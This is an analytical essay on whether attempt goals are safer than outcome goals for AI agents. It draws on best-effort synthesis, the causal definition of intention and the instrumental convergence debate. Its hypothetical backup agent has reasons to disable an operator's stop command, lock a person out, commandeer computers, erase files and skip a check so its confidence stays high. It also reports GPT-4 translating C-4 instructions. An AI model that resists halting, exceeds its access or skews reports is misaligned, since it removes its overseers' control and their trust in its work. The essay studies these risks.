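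Computing a best-effort strategy can take a long time, but in the worst case it is no harder than computing a winning one. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) prove that the problem is *2EXPTIME-complete*, the same as for winning strategies. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in at most 2^(2^p(n)) steps, where n is the size of the input and p is some polynomial. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. If p(n) = n, the limit rises from 256 steps for an input of size 3 to about 4.3 billion for an input of size 5.

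The double exponential comes from the goal formula. To track progress, the algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the states one by one and accepts a sequence if it satisfies the formula. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu note in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) that the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The algorithm's complexity is only singly exponential in the size of the planning domain, and for simple goals such as "eventually the arch stands", it is polynomial in the size of the goal.

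After building the automaton, the algorithm in the planning paper solves two games. In the first, the environment works against the agent, and the solution gives the positions from which the agent can guarantee the goal. In the second, the environment cooperates, and the solution gives the positions from which the goal is possible. The final strategy uses the first solution wherever the agent can guarantee the goal, and the second wherever the goal is only possible.

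De Giacomo and colleagues tested this on tasks in which a robot has to put blocks in a row while a person may interfere. None of these tasks had a winning strategy. Computing a best-effort strategy took about 10–15% longer than computing one that assumes the person will cooperate. So a planner can usually return something useful with little extra computing time, at least on tasks of this kind.

### The robot and the arch

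In an example from the same paper, a robot has to build an arch from blocks in a workplace it shares with a person, who can move blocks after each of the robot's actions. The robot has no winning strategy, because the person can always take the arch apart before it is finished. But the person might help, or might obstruct the robot only some of the time.

One run of the computed strategy goes like this:

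1. All the blocks start in storage. The robot puts one in place, and the person doesn't interfere.
2. The robot places a second block, and the person helps by placing another.
3. Since the person is being helpful, the robot does nothing. The person responds by putting the robot's second block back in storage.
4. The robot puts that block back, and the person adds one more.
5. The robot places the top block without interference, and the arch is complete.

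Oddly, a strategy for doing one's best can include a turn of doing nothing. Doing nothing didn't make the arch impossible, and the robot couldn't have guaranteed the arch anyway. The agent only has to avoid anything that would, in the words of the paper on symbolic methods, "needlessly prevent it from achieving its goal", which is a much weaker requirement than working hard.

Best effort in the technical sense can be weaker still, and sometimes permits no effort at all. Suppose that the person could build the whole arch alone, and could always undo the robot's work. Then a robot that never moves is following a best-effort strategy, because one possible person builds the arch only if the robot keeps out of the way, and a robot that moved would fail with that person. This is an inference from the definition, not a result that De Giacomo and colleagues state.

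### Locking the door

The opposite problem appears if the robot has more power. If it could also lock the person out of the room, nobody else could touch the blocks, and the robot could always finish the arch. This extension of the example is also an inference, not part of the published work.

The robot now has a winning strategy, which is to lock the door and build the arch. When a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so every best-effort strategy must now guarantee the arch. The cooperative strategy from the original example no longer qualifies if it never locks the door, because it fails against a person who keeps removing blocks.

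The robot can work alongside the person for a while before locking the door, as long as it can always lock the door later. But it can't rely forever on the person's goodwill to get the arch built. If the person might take the key on the next turn, a best-effort robot has to lock the door now, unless it has another way to guarantee the arch.

So doing one's best, in this sense, implies no restraint. The person may have had a good reason to remove a block, such as a crack in it, but this doesn't affect whether one strategy dominates another, because the goal is only that the arch stands. A robot that could otherwise do nothing must shut someone out if that guarantees success. The attempt agent, which we hoped would be less dangerous than an outcome agent, then has to choose from the same strategies as an outcome agent that insists on a guarantee.

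A designer can remove the locking action, or forbid the robot to use it while somebody is in the workplace. De Giacomo and colleagues require strategies to respect such preconditions. The designer can also change the goal to "the arch eventually stands and the robot never locks the door". If the robot has no other way to guarantee the arch, there is no longer a winning strategy, and cooperation is a best-effort strategy again. But the designer has to think of every unacceptable way to guarantee the arch. If the robot can hide the blocks from the person instead, that may be a winning strategy too.

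Ordering the goals is more flexible. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) considers a series of goals in which each adds to the one before. The easier goal might be to clean room A, and the harder one to clean room A and deliver a package. An *adaptive strategy* guarantees as many of the goals as possible and keeps open the possibility of achieving as many of the others as possible.

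In the arch example, the robot's behavior depends on which goal comes first. If the person's access comes first, the easier goal is "never lock the door" and the harder one is "never lock the door, and build the arch". The robot then leaves the door unlocked and builds as much of the arch as it can. If the arch comes first, the easier goal is "build the arch" and the harder one is "build the arch without locking the door". The robot then puts off locking the door for as long as it can, but locks it if it can't build the arch otherwise.

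### A causal test of intention

The definition of best effort applies to strategies, and we can't use it to tell whether an agent cares about the arch or about having tried to build it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that can help. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

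For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

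The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans and run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if somebody else were sure to do it. In Ward and colleagues' version of the example, the robot also intends to prevent others from switching it off before it fetches the coffee, which illustrates how outcome goals can create incentives to resist interruption.

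The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, some are matters of chance, and some are the agent's utilities. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ an alternative policy. The central condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes Y held as they would be under π)

If the condition holds, π′ would be at least as good as π with Y held fixed, so causing Y is the agent's reason for preferring π to π′. Ward and colleagues hold outcomes fixed only in particular circumstances. They also require that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the condition. Without this requirement, the set could include side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car, along with the outcomes that matter. The rule also lets an agent have several reasons. Someone might give to charity to help people,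 impress friends and get a tax deduction, but prefer to keep the money if the gift brought only one of these benefits.

All of this depends on the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues use a well-known case from philosophy in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

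### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

The administrator can use the definition to distinguish two backup agents that behave identically on an ordinary night. She asks of each agent whether sitting idle would be just as good as copying to one disk if idling also led to a complete copy.

For the outcome agent, copying has an expected utility of 0.95, as before, and idling normally has an expected utility of 0. But if we hold the copy's existence fixed at what it would have been if the agent had made the copy, idling also has an expected utility of 0.95. Idling is then as good as copying, so the outcome agent intends to bring about the copy.

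On the procedure reading, an attempt agent has a utility of 1 for carrying out the backup routine and 0 for anything else. Copying therefore has an expected utility of 1, and idling has an expected utility of 0. Idling would still have an expected utility of 0 if a complete copy were certain to exist, so the agent doesn't intend to bring about the copy. The agent intends to have carried out the routine, because idling would be as good as copying if the routine were guaranteed to count as carried out.

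The same conclusion follows from the causal diagram. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that outcome and on to its utility. For the outcome agent, the path runs from copying, through the copy, to utility. For the procedure agent, no arrow leads from the copy to utility, so it cannot intend the copy.

An attempt to make a copy has to aim at a copy, yet on Ward and colleagues' definition the procedure agent doesn't intend one. This is possible because their definition identifies the agent's reason for acting, which can differ from the target that makes the action an attempt. The runner who will get a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes is a similar case. She has to aim at that time to be trying. But if she were guaranteed to finish in time while walking, she would still run, because walking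 wouldn't earn her the money. So on their definition she doesn't intend to finish in under five minutes.

The test works less well on the other readings of "try". On the maximising reading, if a copy is certain to exist whatever the agent does, every action makes it equally probable, so doing nothing counts as trying as hard as possible. This agent has no more reason to run the routine than the outcome agent does. An agent on the threshold reading may also stop, if it only needs the probability to have reached the stated level. The test can therefore distinguish an outcome agent from one that must take a particular action, but not from one whose standard of trying depends only on the probability of A.

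We usually can't look up a real system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the definition, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They show that this version matches the original if the agent would behave optimally under every such guarantee and departs from its default behaviour only for a strictly better result. For example, the administrator could ensure that a complete copy will exist whatever the agent does, make sure the agent knows this, and see whether it still runs the routine.

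Ward and colleagues apply this to the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual location. When experimenters put the coin right in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

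Applying the test naively can mislead, as another conversation shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test would then imply that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new sentence may have changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless.

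The administrator could run into the same problem. If she tells the agent that a complete copy already exists, the agent may take this as a hint to stop, and then even an agent whose goal is to follow instructions will look as though it wanted the copy. It would be better to let the agent discover the copy itself. If it keeps working, it might want to have followed the routine, or it might want a log that looks good to a grader. She could distinguish these by also guaranteeing a good log and checking whether the agent still does the work.

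## What an outcome goal gives an agent reason to do

An outcome agent's goal for the backup is only that the copy exists at midnight, but this goal gives the agent reasons to do other things, such as checking its work repeatedly or making sure that nobody stops it. The backup example is simple enough that we can calculate how strong these reasons are.

### How many passes to make

Suppose the agent now works in passes. In each pass, it copies the database, compares the copy with the original and repairs any errors. Each pass cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was, so the probability of a complete copy at midnight is 0.9 after one pass, 0.99 after two, 0.999 after three and 1 − 10⁻ⁿ after n. As before, these probabilities are also the agent's expected utilities.

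If the agent loses nothing by making another pass, it never has a reason to stop. At ten minutes per pass, it will make all twelve that fit between ten o'clock and midnight, although the last only cuts the chance of failure from one in 100 billion to one in a trillion.

Now suppose that each pass costs the agent 0.001.

| Passes | Probability of success | Gain from the latest pass | Expected utility after costs |
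|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9959 |

The agent stops after three passes, because the fourth gains 0.0009 and costs 0.001.

Only losses to the agent count here. The passes might slow the network for everyone in the building, but that makes no difference to an agent that cares only about the copy. One way to give the agent something to lose is to give it a second goal. Suppose it also has to finish a report by midnight, which is worth 0.1 to it, and each pass lowers its chance of finishing by one percentage point. Each pass then lowers the expected value of the report by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, as in the table.

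Even a tiny penalty for each pass stops the agent fairly soon. Making the penalty ten times smaller adds only one pass, so at 0.000001 per pass the agent stops after six. But the penalty could shrink as the agent goes along, perhaps because it finds easier ways to check. If the penalty is 0.1 for the first pass, 0.01 for the second, 0.001 for the third and so on, every pass gains nine times its penalty, and the agent again has no reason to stop.

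### The value of not being stopped

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that an operator halts the agent before the copy is complete, in which case no copy will exist at midnight. With three passes, the probability of success falls from 0.999 to 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949. Preventing the halt is therefore worth up to about 0.05 in probability of success to the agent. The agent's goal thus gives it a reason to prevent others from stopping it, which is called an *interruption incentive*.

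However many passes the agent plans, its chance of success stays below 0.95 while the operator might halt it. After three passes, the operator accounts for about 98% of the remaining risk of failure. The incentive is also weaker for an agent that is less likely to succeed. If an agent would succeed only half the time when left alone, the same 5% risk of being halted lowers its chance of success by just 0.025.

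The agent could reduce the risk of being stopped in harmless ways, such as finishing early or sending the operator a progress report so that she doesn't worry. It could also disable her stop command. The goal gives the agent no reason to prefer the harmless methods, so it will use whichever method most helps achieve the outcome, after accounting for that method's drawbacks.

The risk of getting caught can restrain an agent with an outcome goal. Suppose the operator is 5% likely to halt the agent if it leaves the stop command alone, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.999 if it isn't halted. Suppose also that an attempt to disable the command works with probability q, and that the operator always notices a failed attempt and halts the agent. Trying to disable the command then gives a success probability of q × 0.999, against 0.95 × 0.999 for leaving it alone, so the agent should try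 only if q is above 0.95. The risk restrains the agent less if it is likely to be halted anyway. If the operator were already 50% likely to halt it, any q above 0.5 would be enough.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that even an agent that places no final value on its own survival may have an instrumental reason to be around later, because it can then help to achieve its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell famously put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, a point Tarsney (2025) repeats in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

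The goal gives the agent a reason to keep running only when that helps finish the copy. If the agent has started a script that will finish the copy equally well without it, it has no reason to resist a halt. If the agent is slowing down the disk and the script would work better without it, it has a reason to shut itself down. An agent that wanted to survive would resist being halted in both cases.

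The backup agent has no ambition or wish to dominate anyone, but it still gains 0.05 by keeping the operator away. This answers part of a complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes his view that stories about dangerous AI project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. Pinker is right, though, that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

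The operator may have an excellent reason to halt the agent. Perhaps she has noticed that it is copying customers' medical records onto an unencrypted disk. The value of preventing the halt is still 0.05, because the agent's utility depends only on the copy. (An attempt agent's reasons would depend on what counts as trying, and only experiments can tell us whether existing language models resist being shut down.)

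### Thirty-two paperclips

Asking an agent for a limited amount of something may not limit how much work it does. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then check again and again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the same argument about an order for exactly one million paperclips, since the AI may always assign some probability to having hallucinated making them or having false memories.

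This is *over-verification*, spending ever more resources to become surer that a goal has been met. The order limits the number of paperclips but not how sure the agent should be that it has made them. *Superintelligence 12* lists this case under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, harming us in the process.

Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring resources requires no sacrifice that matters to the agent. In the backup model, this means that passes require no sacrifice, or one that shrinks fast enough. Bostrom expects the sacrifice to shrink for an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. He allows that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may not find it worthwhile to get more, and that competitors may already have taken what is available.

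Humans don't usually count things forever, partly because we have other things to do. Someone who has counted the chairs for a wedding twice could count them again, but that would delay the flowers. Likewise, when an agent has several aims, each check takes time and resources it could use for the others. Some of its aims may also conflict directly with taking more resources. For example, an agent that cares about a forest won't cut it down to build a data centre for counting paperclips.

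But having many goals, as people do, helps only if at least one of them competes with the checking and so gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose the administrator asks for backups of three databases instead of one. The agent now has three goals, but more disks and computing power help with all of them. Once it has made the three copies, it can still spend the rest of the night checking them.

### Milk by midnight

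A limit on time might work better than a limit on quantity. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to improve her own mind, develop technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

That is right until the milk arrives. Once Sia has delivered it, she has nothing else to do, and she can't be completely sure she succeeded. The carton may contain slightly less than a quart, or her memory of the delivery may be false. If she finds a mistake, she can still bring you milk, and late milk serves her goal better than none. So "as soon as possible" makes her hurry at first but gives her no reason to stop checking afterwards.

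A fixed deadline ends the agent's reason to keep checking. If Sia has to deliver the milk within ten minutes, then after ten minutes she has either succeeded or failed, and checking can't change which. Bostrom mentions the general principle that, in standard models, information that will never affect your decisions has no value to you.

The administrator's order already has a deadline. At five past midnight, the backup agent might still discover that its copy was incomplete, but it can no longer affect whether a complete copy existed at midnight. It then has no reason to make another pass, even one that uses no resources. If the agent thinks there is a tiny chance that its clock is fast and midnight hasn't come yet, it still has a reason to make such a pass. But a clock is easier to trust than a proof that no error of any kind has occurred, and the agent will stop if each pass uses an appreciable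 amount of resources.

A deadline also doesn't limit what the agent does before it. If the agent can run passes in parallel on its colleagues' computers, it has a reason to take over as many of those computers as it can before midnight.

The agent still has an incentive to avoid interruption. At eleven o'clock, a 5% chance of a halt still lowers its chance of success by about 0.05. The deadline can even make interruptions worse for it. If the administrator had asked for a copy "at some point", an operator could pause the agent for two hours and then let it continue with almost no effect on its chance of success. With a midnight deadline, a two-hour pause at ten would make the agent fail, just as a permanent halt would.

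Most backups happen every night, and a repeated goal can prevent over-verification because excessive measures on one night put later copies at risk. Suppose the agent wants a complete copy at midnight on each of the next 365 nights, with each copy worth 1. Taking over a colleague's computer for a fourth pass tonight adds 0.0009 to the expected value of tonight's copy. But if it has even a one in 1,000 chance of getting the agent removed for the rest of the year, it reduces the expected value of the later copies by about 0.001 × 364 × 0.999, or 0.36. So the agent leaves the computer alone.

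The same repetition strengthens the interruption incentive. A 5% chance of a permanent halt on the first evening now reduces the expected output by about 0.05 × 365 × 0.999, or 18 copies, if nobody else would make them. The agent avoids annoying the people who could remove it, but it also has much more reason to make sure they can't. If it succeeds, the risk of removal no longer restrains it.

### From useful means to catastrophe

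The backup agent's interruption incentive comes from one particular goal. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is much more general: some means would increase the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Tarsney notes that later writers have often grouped such means as *power*.

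Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both are true, we can predict some things about a very capable agent without knowing its final goal. Even an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Humans might be a threat, and their bodies certainly contain material it could use.

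The thesis contains an inference from what would be useful to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

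Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money to some extent. But hardly anyone pursues total control over humanity, and most people find the prospect unappealing. Gallow similarly says that becoming a billionaire might help him pursue his ends but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

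In the backup model, preventing the halt would raise the agent's chance of success, but an agent that also puts a value of 0.1 on leaving the operator in control won't lock her out to gain 0.05. The original agent doesn't have that second value, so Thorstad's example of the bank doesn't apply to it. Whether an agent will take a harmful action that serves its goal therefore depends on what else it cares about, and how much.

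Thorstad doubts that capable AI agents will care so little about anything besides their goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it wouldn't, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that the model didn't put the goal he gave it above everything else, and that we can't assume a superintelligent agent would understand instructions less well.

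This is some evidence that a language model which receives an outcome goal as an instruction doesn't adopt it as its only final goal. It's weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task, since the model only had to answer a question about an imaginary case. *Superintelligence 12* also reports an older reply from Bostrom's chapter, that an AI may know what we meant but not care, because its goal is what we wrote. The model must therefore act on what we meant as well as understand it.

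Thorstad accepts that training will produce some wrong goals. Even an agent that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned. But he thinks that the known examples involve errors far smaller than a catastrophe would require, and that many of them come from very simple systems. He expects agents trained in a broader range of environments to go wrong in fewer ways. That is reasonable, but how large an error must be to matter also depends on how much the agent can do. For example, an agent that undervalues its operator's control does little harm if it can access only one disk.

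### Goals chosen at random

Bostrom's thesis concerns agents whose goals we don't know, so one way to test it is to choose goals at random. Gallow does this with an imagined agent, Sia. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out, without favouring any outcome, and assumes that Sia maximises expected utility. He lets her care about her actions as well as their results. He then asks which choices she is likely to make.

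If Sia's values are random and there are only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, because for every set of values that favours the first, an equally likely set favours the second. For example, Sia is no more likely to prefer taking time off to gather resources than calculating pi, if those are the only options. With more than two options, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with one certain outcome is the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low, while the expected utility of an action with several possible outcomes is an average, which is usually closer to the middle. The highest expected utility among many options tends to be extreme, so it more often belongs to an action with a predictable result.

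Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose freely between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose a. Keeping them lets her take the better of two outcomes, whereas changing them gives her only one. If all three outcomes have independent values from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow notes that Sia may therefore resist being shut down by people who want to change her desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

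Finally, Sia is biased towards options that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If the prizes have independent random values from the same distribution, the first day's prize is the best only one time in ten, so she passes it up nine times in ten.

Gallow shows that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Taking the safe option now is only one plan, and many other plans begin with a round of roulette. If her values are random and she chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

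Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some grains of truth but is mostly false. Even where he finds a bias, it makes an agent more likely to do something, but not necessarily likely. His results are a good reason not to infer a desire for resources from intelligence alone. We can infer much less from them about the backup agent, because its goal isn't random. We know that it wants a copy and that a halt would prevent one.

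### Counting options

Some computer scientists have tried to prove general results about power. Thorstad discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power roughly as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states the agent can visit, while shutdown is a single state it can never leave.

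Suppose we assign a reward to each state and then shuffle the rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward, the agent shuts down. But most shuffles put the highest reward somewhere else, so under most of them the agent prefers to keep going. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the agent prefers the action with more options under at least as many shuffles as it prefers the other. They conjecture that agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents.

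Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of each room's options, the theorem now implies that most agents will tend to enter Dreamland. So either we can keep most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will treat Dreamland's states as much the same and ignore how many there are. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but if it is right, the number of states is also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

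The example of the backup agent supports his point. The agent would avoid Dreamland just as it avoids a halt, because neither leads to a copy, no matter how many ways of counting sheep there are. Counting options is unnecessary if we know the agent's goal and may mislead us if we don't.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little from shuffles about which goals an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap these numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, a crime gets the highest value in most shuffles, but he is no more likely to become a criminal. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals much more likely than others.

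An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. It divides the world into regions, and the agent can move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever it gains something elsewhere by doing so. If what happens in the region matters to the agent by at most some amount c, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

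The backup agent might face this choice with a colleague's files, which it could erase to make room for another pass. Suppose it values leaving them alone at 0.002. It will erase them for a third pass, which gains 0.009, but not for a fourth, which gains only 0.0009. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds such results plausible but unsurprising, and compares an agent that cares nothing for humans to himself grinding coffee beans. He points out that the model gives no reason to expect a low weight on the region where humans live, and that designers could set a high one. That is easy in the model but harder with a trained agent, whose developers choose a reward and then have to find out which goal it learned.

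Tarsney defends a more limited version of Bostrom's thesis. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, and values each point in the tree by the best expected utility the agent can get from there. If one point offers everything that another does and more, it is at least as good for every possible goal. But often each point offers something the other lacks. A backup agent might have to choose between a faster network and a second disk, and we can't say which gives it more power without knowing its goal. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is a convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

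He thinks the thesis becomes more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would be useful for nearly any goal because an agent that had it could bring about nearly any outcome, but it would still have to be worth the effort and risk of getting it. An agent that can control only a few disks is far from having such power, and we can predict its behaviour better from the exact wording of its goal and the other things it values.

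## What an attempt goal gives an agent reason to do

An order to try may be safer than an order to succeed, but how much safer depends on what "try" means. We can use the backup model to calculate figures for each of the four readings. As before, the agent works in ten-minute passes between ten o'clock and midnight, and n passes produce a complete copy with probability 1 − 10⁻ⁿ. Suppose for now that the agent loses nothing by making a pass and that nobody will halt it.

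| Goal | Work done | Stops at | Probability of a complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | 12 passes | 12.00 | 1 − 10⁻¹² |
| Attempt goal, maximising reading | 12 passes | 12.00 | 1 − 10⁻¹² |
| Attempt goal, threshold reading (level 0.99) | 2 passes | 10.20 | 0.99 |
| Attempt goal, procedure reading (routine of one pass) | 1 pass | 10.10 | 0.9 |
| Attempt goal, token reading | One copy command | 10.01 | At most 0.9 |

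These figures, like the rest of the arithmetic about the backup agent, are inferences from the definitions and not published results.

### Trying as hard as possible

The first two rows match, and they would in any other example. The outcome agent's expected utility for a plan is the probability of A given that plan, so it chooses the plan that makes A most probable. On the maximising reading, trying means choosing that plan, so the attempt agent chooses it too. If several plans tie for the highest probability, both agents choose from among them.

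Telling a capable agent to try as hard as it possibly can is in effect telling it to make sure of the outcome, and this holds for harmful plans too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator will halt the agent, and the agent can reliably remove that chance by disabling the stop command. A plan that leaves the command alone then no longer counts as trying as hard as it can.

If each pass carries a penalty, the attempt agent may make more passes than the outcome agent. With a penalty of 0.001 per pass, the outcome agent stops after three. Suppose the attempt agent gets 1 for choosing the plan that makes a copy most probable and 0 for any other plan, minus the same penalties. Three passes then give it a score of −0.003, because a better plan was available, while twelve give it 1 − 0.012 = 0.988, so it makes all twelve. A designer can avoid this by scoring each attempt at P(A given the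 plan) instead. After penalties, each plan then has the same value for the attempt agent as for the outcome agent, so both stop after three passes.

The two agents can still differ after bad luck. Suppose the disk breaks at 11.30 and there is another one in the drawer. The outcome agent has no copy, so it starts again. The attempt agent also starts again if its goal covers the whole evening. But if its goal was only to make the best choice at ten o'clock, it has already done so and has no reason to start again.

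### Reaching a stated level

On the threshold reading with a level of 0.99, the agent stops after two passes. It has no reason to make a third, so it has no reason to take over a colleague's computer to make one.

Unfortunately, this restraint may not survive a risk of being halted. With a 5% chance of a halt, no number of passes brings the probability of a copy up to 0.95, let alone 0.99. The agent can reach its level only by making a halt less likely. If it makes three passes, it needs

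(1 − h) × 0.999 ≥ 0.99

where h is the remaining chance of a halt, so h has to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. A progress report that reassures the operator might be enough, but so might disabling her stop command.

The threshold agent may even take risks here that the outcome agent wouldn't. Suppose it has to raise the probability of a copy to 0.99 by eleven o'clock, and the operator decides at half past eleven whether to halt it. If she catches it tampering with the stop command, she will certainly halt it. The outcome agent tampers only if it is more than 95% likely to succeed. The threshold agent is certain to fail if it leaves the command alone, because the probability of a copy will still be below 0.95 at eleven o'clock. It therefore does better to tamper, even if its chance of success is only 1%.

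One solution is to choose a lower level, such as 0.94, which the agent can reach without tampering because two passes give 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. But the designer must then guess the chance of a halt in advance, and if it turns out to be 10%, the agent can't reach 0.94 without tampering. A more reliable solution is to apply the level to the probability of a copy *given that nobody halts the agent*. That probability is 0.99 after two passes, however likely the operator is to intervene.

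The designer also has to decide whether the probability that counts is the agent's own confidence or the objective chance. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that each pass cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, but thinks there is a 10% chance that each pass only halves it, and it can't find out which. Its own confidence in the copy reaches 0.99 after four passes. If the objective chance has to be at least 0.99, the agent needs seven passes to be certain of meeting its goal, because six halvings still leave a chance of failure above 1%. Capping the required probability therefore doesn't cap how sure the agent should be of having reached it, and the three extra passes are a mild form of over-verification.

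If the goal depends only on the agent's own confidence at midnight, the agent may prefer not to check the copy. Suppose it has made two passes and is 99% confident. At 11.55, too late for another pass, a colleague offers a quick test that would reveal whether the copy is complete. The agent will meet its goal if it declines, because its confidence will stay at 99%, but the test has a 1% chance of revealing a bad copy and reducing that confidence to zero. So it declines, and the administrator may replace the server without knowing that she has no backup.

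### Following a routine and making a gesture

On the procedure reading, an agent whose routine is one pass stops at 10:10, when there is still a 1 in 10 chance that the copy is incomplete. A second pass would cut that to 1 in 100, but the agent has no reason to make it, even if doing so has no downside. The quality of the work therefore depends on whoever wrote the routine, who has to foresee that one pass isn't enough and ask for two.

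On the token reading, an agent is done after one copy command, even if the command returns an error. It won't take over anyone's computer, but it is of little use to the administrator.

An administrator would like something in between, such as an agent that notices the error, tries another disk, and gives up before it does any damage. She can get roughly that in ordinary conditions with the threshold or procedure reading, if she chooses the level or the routine well. The maximising reading sets the highest standard without requiring her to choose anything, which may be why people use it when they give orders to other people.

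### The switch and the lottery ticket

*Trying to Try* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, is about how people often settle for a token effort while believing that they are doing their best. It starts with Yoda's advice in *Star Wars*: "Do. Or do not. There is no try." Yudkowsky used to think this advice was stupid, since nobody can succeed just by deciding to.

Yudkowsky came to think that Yoda had a point about people who make trying their goal. If your goal is to *try* to flip a switch, you only need a plan that might flip it, which is much easier to get than a flipped switch. Likewise, buying a lottery ticket counts as trying to make a million dollars, even though the odds are terrible. Yudkowsky adds that it even counts as trying your best if you had only one dollar left after buying lunch.

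The lottery player claims to use the maximising reading but applies it dishonestly. He counts only the money he is willing to spend as "available". For proof that his plan is the best, he can think of a worse one and compare the two. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people find it far easier to convince themselves that they are maximising their chance of success than that they will succeed.

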